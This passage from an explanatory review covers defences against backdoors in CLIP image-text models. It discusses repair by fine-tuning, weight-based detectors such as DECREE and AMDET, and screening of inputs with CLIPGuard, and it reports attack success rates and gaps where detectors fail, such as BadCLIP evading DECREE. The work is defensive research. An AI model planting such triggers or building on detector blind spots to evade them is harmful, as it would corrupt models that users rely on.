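PAR did better than CleanCLIP in every comparison, and both lowered clean accuracy by about four or five percentage points. PAR's advantage was small on BadCLIP, though, and the plain striped patch still worked about half the time. On the ViT-B/32 model, PAR also failed to protect image-to-text search from the blended triangles. The target caption still appeared in the top five for 91.5% of triggered pictures, but a user who tested the repaired model only as a classifier would miss this, because the classifier gave the target label to only 15.9%.

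A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. Artificial data had a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues repaired the ViT-B/32 model with 250,000 pairs made by an image generator, the striped patch's success rate fell to 15.9%, and with 500,000 pairs it fell to 3.7%. Clean accuracy was 50.0% and 48.0% respectively, compared with 54.4% when they used real pairs. This may be the most practical version of the method for someone who has no dataset they trust.

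### Choosing the repair data with a second model

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* keeps CleanCLIP's fine-tuning method but chooses the clean pairs using an image segmentation model, which marks the region each object occupies. The suspect CLIP model first lists the objects in a picture, and the segmentation model then searches for each of them. In one example, the suspect model lists an umbrella, a boat, an ocean, a river and water for a picture that contains the trigger. The segmentation model finds the boat and the water but no umbrella, so "umbrella" becomes a suspect label. The repair data then include more pairs from the flagged labels.

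The check detected between 87.4% and 90.1% of triggered pictures in sets of 500 and 1,000. The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate on clean pictures, so these results don't show how well the check would work on a mixed stream. For the backdoored version of OpenAI's CLIP, the repair reduced attack success from 94.60% to 13.87% and kept clean accuracy at 58.20%, compared with 17.00% and 57.00% for CleanCLIP. The repair used 250,000 pairs for OpenAI's CLIP and 100,000 for the CC3M models, the same amounts as CleanCLIP, although the paper describes its repair set as compact.

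The gain is small enough that a second run might change it, and it doesn't extend to every trigger. After this repair, 12.30% of attacks with the warping trigger still succeeded on a CC3M model, whereas Bansal and colleagues reported 0.1% for CleanCLIP on a similar model. The experiments don't include BadCLIP or BadCLIP++. A segmentation model might well detect that a picture contains no banana, whatever the patch looks like, but fine-tuning would still have to separate the patched images from the images of real bananas around them.

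### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Repairing a model lowers its accuracy, so users would like to know first whether it has a backdoor. DECREE, a detector for image encoders, searches for the smallest pattern that makes many different pictures produce similar embeddings. This pattern covers much less of the image in a backdoored encoder than in a clean one, because the backdoor already maps pictures containing its trigger to similar embeddings.

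DECREE scores an encoder by dividing the size of the recovered pattern by the largest possible size, and flags any score below 0.1 as suspicious. For a clean CLIP encoder, Liang and colleagues recovered a pattern of size 25,205 out of a possible 150,528 (the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image), which gives a score of 0.167. DECREE caught the patch attack of Carlini and Terzis, which scored 0.054, and a blended trigger, which scored 0.048. It missed BadCLIP, which scored 0.136. BadCLIP had changed the weights so little that the recovered pattern was spread over the whole image, as it was for the clean encoder. Each score comes from a single model, so these results don't show how often DECREE raises a false alarm.

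Text encoders need a different search, because the attacker's trigger is a word or a sentence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, base theirs on what a trigger does to the tokens, the words or word pieces into which a text encoder divides its input. In a backdoored encoder, most of the attention goes to the trigger, so every other token takes on its meaning. The average similarity between all $N$ tokens of a prompt,

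$$
\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j),
$$

rises to around 0.8 when the trigger is present, well above its usual level.

The user doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possible phrase. AMDET therefore learns a single vector and inserts it at the start of ordinary prompts. It adjusts the vector so that the tokens become alike and the output moves away from both the encoder's normal output and that of a trusted reference model. AMDET reports a backdoor only if the tokens become nearly identical in at least 99% of test prompts and the output points away from the original in at least 95%.

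The search also succeeded on OpenAI's official CLIP, which nobody is known to have backdoored. With the recovered vector in the prompt, an image generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. Wang and colleagues call this a natural backdoor feature. To avoid flagging every clean model, they examine how the loss changes around the recovered vector. In a deliberately backdoored encoder, the loss rises smoothly in every direction from the vector, while in a clean one it changes irregularly. The method measures the curvature of the loss at many nearby points and flags the encoder only if at least 80% of the values are positive.

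AMDET needs the full weights, 4,000 prompts and a reference model that the user trusts. It detected nothing when the researchers removed the comparison with the reference model. A scan takes five to six minutes on one graphics card. The researchers tested 1,800 encoders backdoored with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens and 1,800 clean fine-tuned encoders, drawn from three model families. In the table, "text target" means the attacker linked the trigger to another text, and "image target" means the attacker linked it to an image.

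| Encoder | Target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 87.30% | 91.67% |
| CLIP | Image | 87.74% | 90.67% |
| LongCLIP | Text | 88.29% | 98.00% |
| LongCLIP | Image | 87.88% | 94.65% |
| SigLIP | Text | 100.0% | 79.67% |
| SigLIP | Image | 100.0% | 78.66% |

Recall is the share of backdoored encoders that the method caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. If each test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, the method wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP encoders. That rate is high for a public repository where backdoors are rare, because out of 1,000 downloads with ten backdoored models, the method would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. For SigLIP, it raised no false alarms but missed one backdoored model in five.

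Recall stayed at 96% or above even when the attacker knew about the method and penalised token similarity during training. It fell to about 80% when one model contained several triggers. The method's larger limitations are that it examines only text encoders and that the attackers in these tests manipulated the training loss. It would be a sensible check for attacks like BadTextTower, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in an image encoder that is triggered by a patch.

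Inspection can also lead directly to repair. *CLIP-Inspector* examines models whose text prompts someone else has tuned. It reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and picks the class with the most anomalous result. The user then adds the reconstructed pattern to clean labelled pictures and fine-tunes the model to give their true labels, which brought attack success below 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks these examples, which pair something like the trigger with the correct label. The user needs both the model's weights and labelled data for the task.

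### Screening pictures while the model is in use

Some users reach the model through an online service and can't see its weights, so they can only check its inputs and outputs. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes BDetCLIP as a method that compares each picture with contrasting text prompts and looks for an abnormal pattern of similarities. A trigger largely determines the embedding of the picture that carries it, so changing the prompts may affect that picture's scores differently from those of an ordinary picture.

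This check requires similarity scores between images and texts, but not the model's weights or training data. It doesn't suit a system that uses only the image encoder. It can flag a suspicious picture without locating the trigger, so the user has to reject the picture or inspect it. *BadCLIP++* describes such checks as needing little computation but being weaker against stealthy attacks or attackers who adapt to the checks.

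Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own method, CLIPGuard, tries to find the trigger and paint over it. It divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$
\Delta_i = \lVert e_i - e_0 \rVert_2
$$

where $e_0$ is the embedding of the whole picture and $e_i$ the embedding with cell $i$ covered. A small patch that controls the embedding should produce a large shift when covered. A segmentation model then outlines the objects in the sensitive cells, and an inpainting program fills each outline with plausible background. If the embedding moves a long way and the picture's similarity to its top predicted labels drops, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repainted version.

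Covering the dog in a clean photograph would have the same two effects, so some loss of accuracy is likely. On STL-10, a ten-class dataset, CLIPGuard reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.23% to 3.34%, but clean accuracy also fell from 88.60% to 81.67%. The paper does not report a separate false alarm rate.

CLIPGuard's comparison with other defences is hard to trust. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say they used a ViT-B/16 encoder and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, yet clean accuracy without a defence is below 62% in every row, far lower than one would expect with ten easy classes. For their physical trigger, they report 99.80% attack success without a defence, 62.30% after CleanCLIP and 42.40% after PAR. Singh and colleagues published the same three figures for a striped patch on a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The figures for CLIPGuard may still be right, but they need an independent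 test.

The paper's main experiments also used fine-tuning data that was 10% poisoned, and no experiment used less than 5%, far above any plausible rate in a web scrape. A backdoor learned less thoroughly may shift the embedding less and be harder to locate. Triggers that cover the whole picture should be even harder to locate because no single region contains them, although the paper reports that a blended trigger succeeded only about 6% of the time after the defence.

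With an 8 × 8 grid, the method needs at least 64 extra passes through the encoder for each picture. It took 0.16 seconds per picture on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the larger images. That is fast enough for a service that checks occasional uploads, but at the slower speed one graphics card would need about three years to check 100 million pictures.
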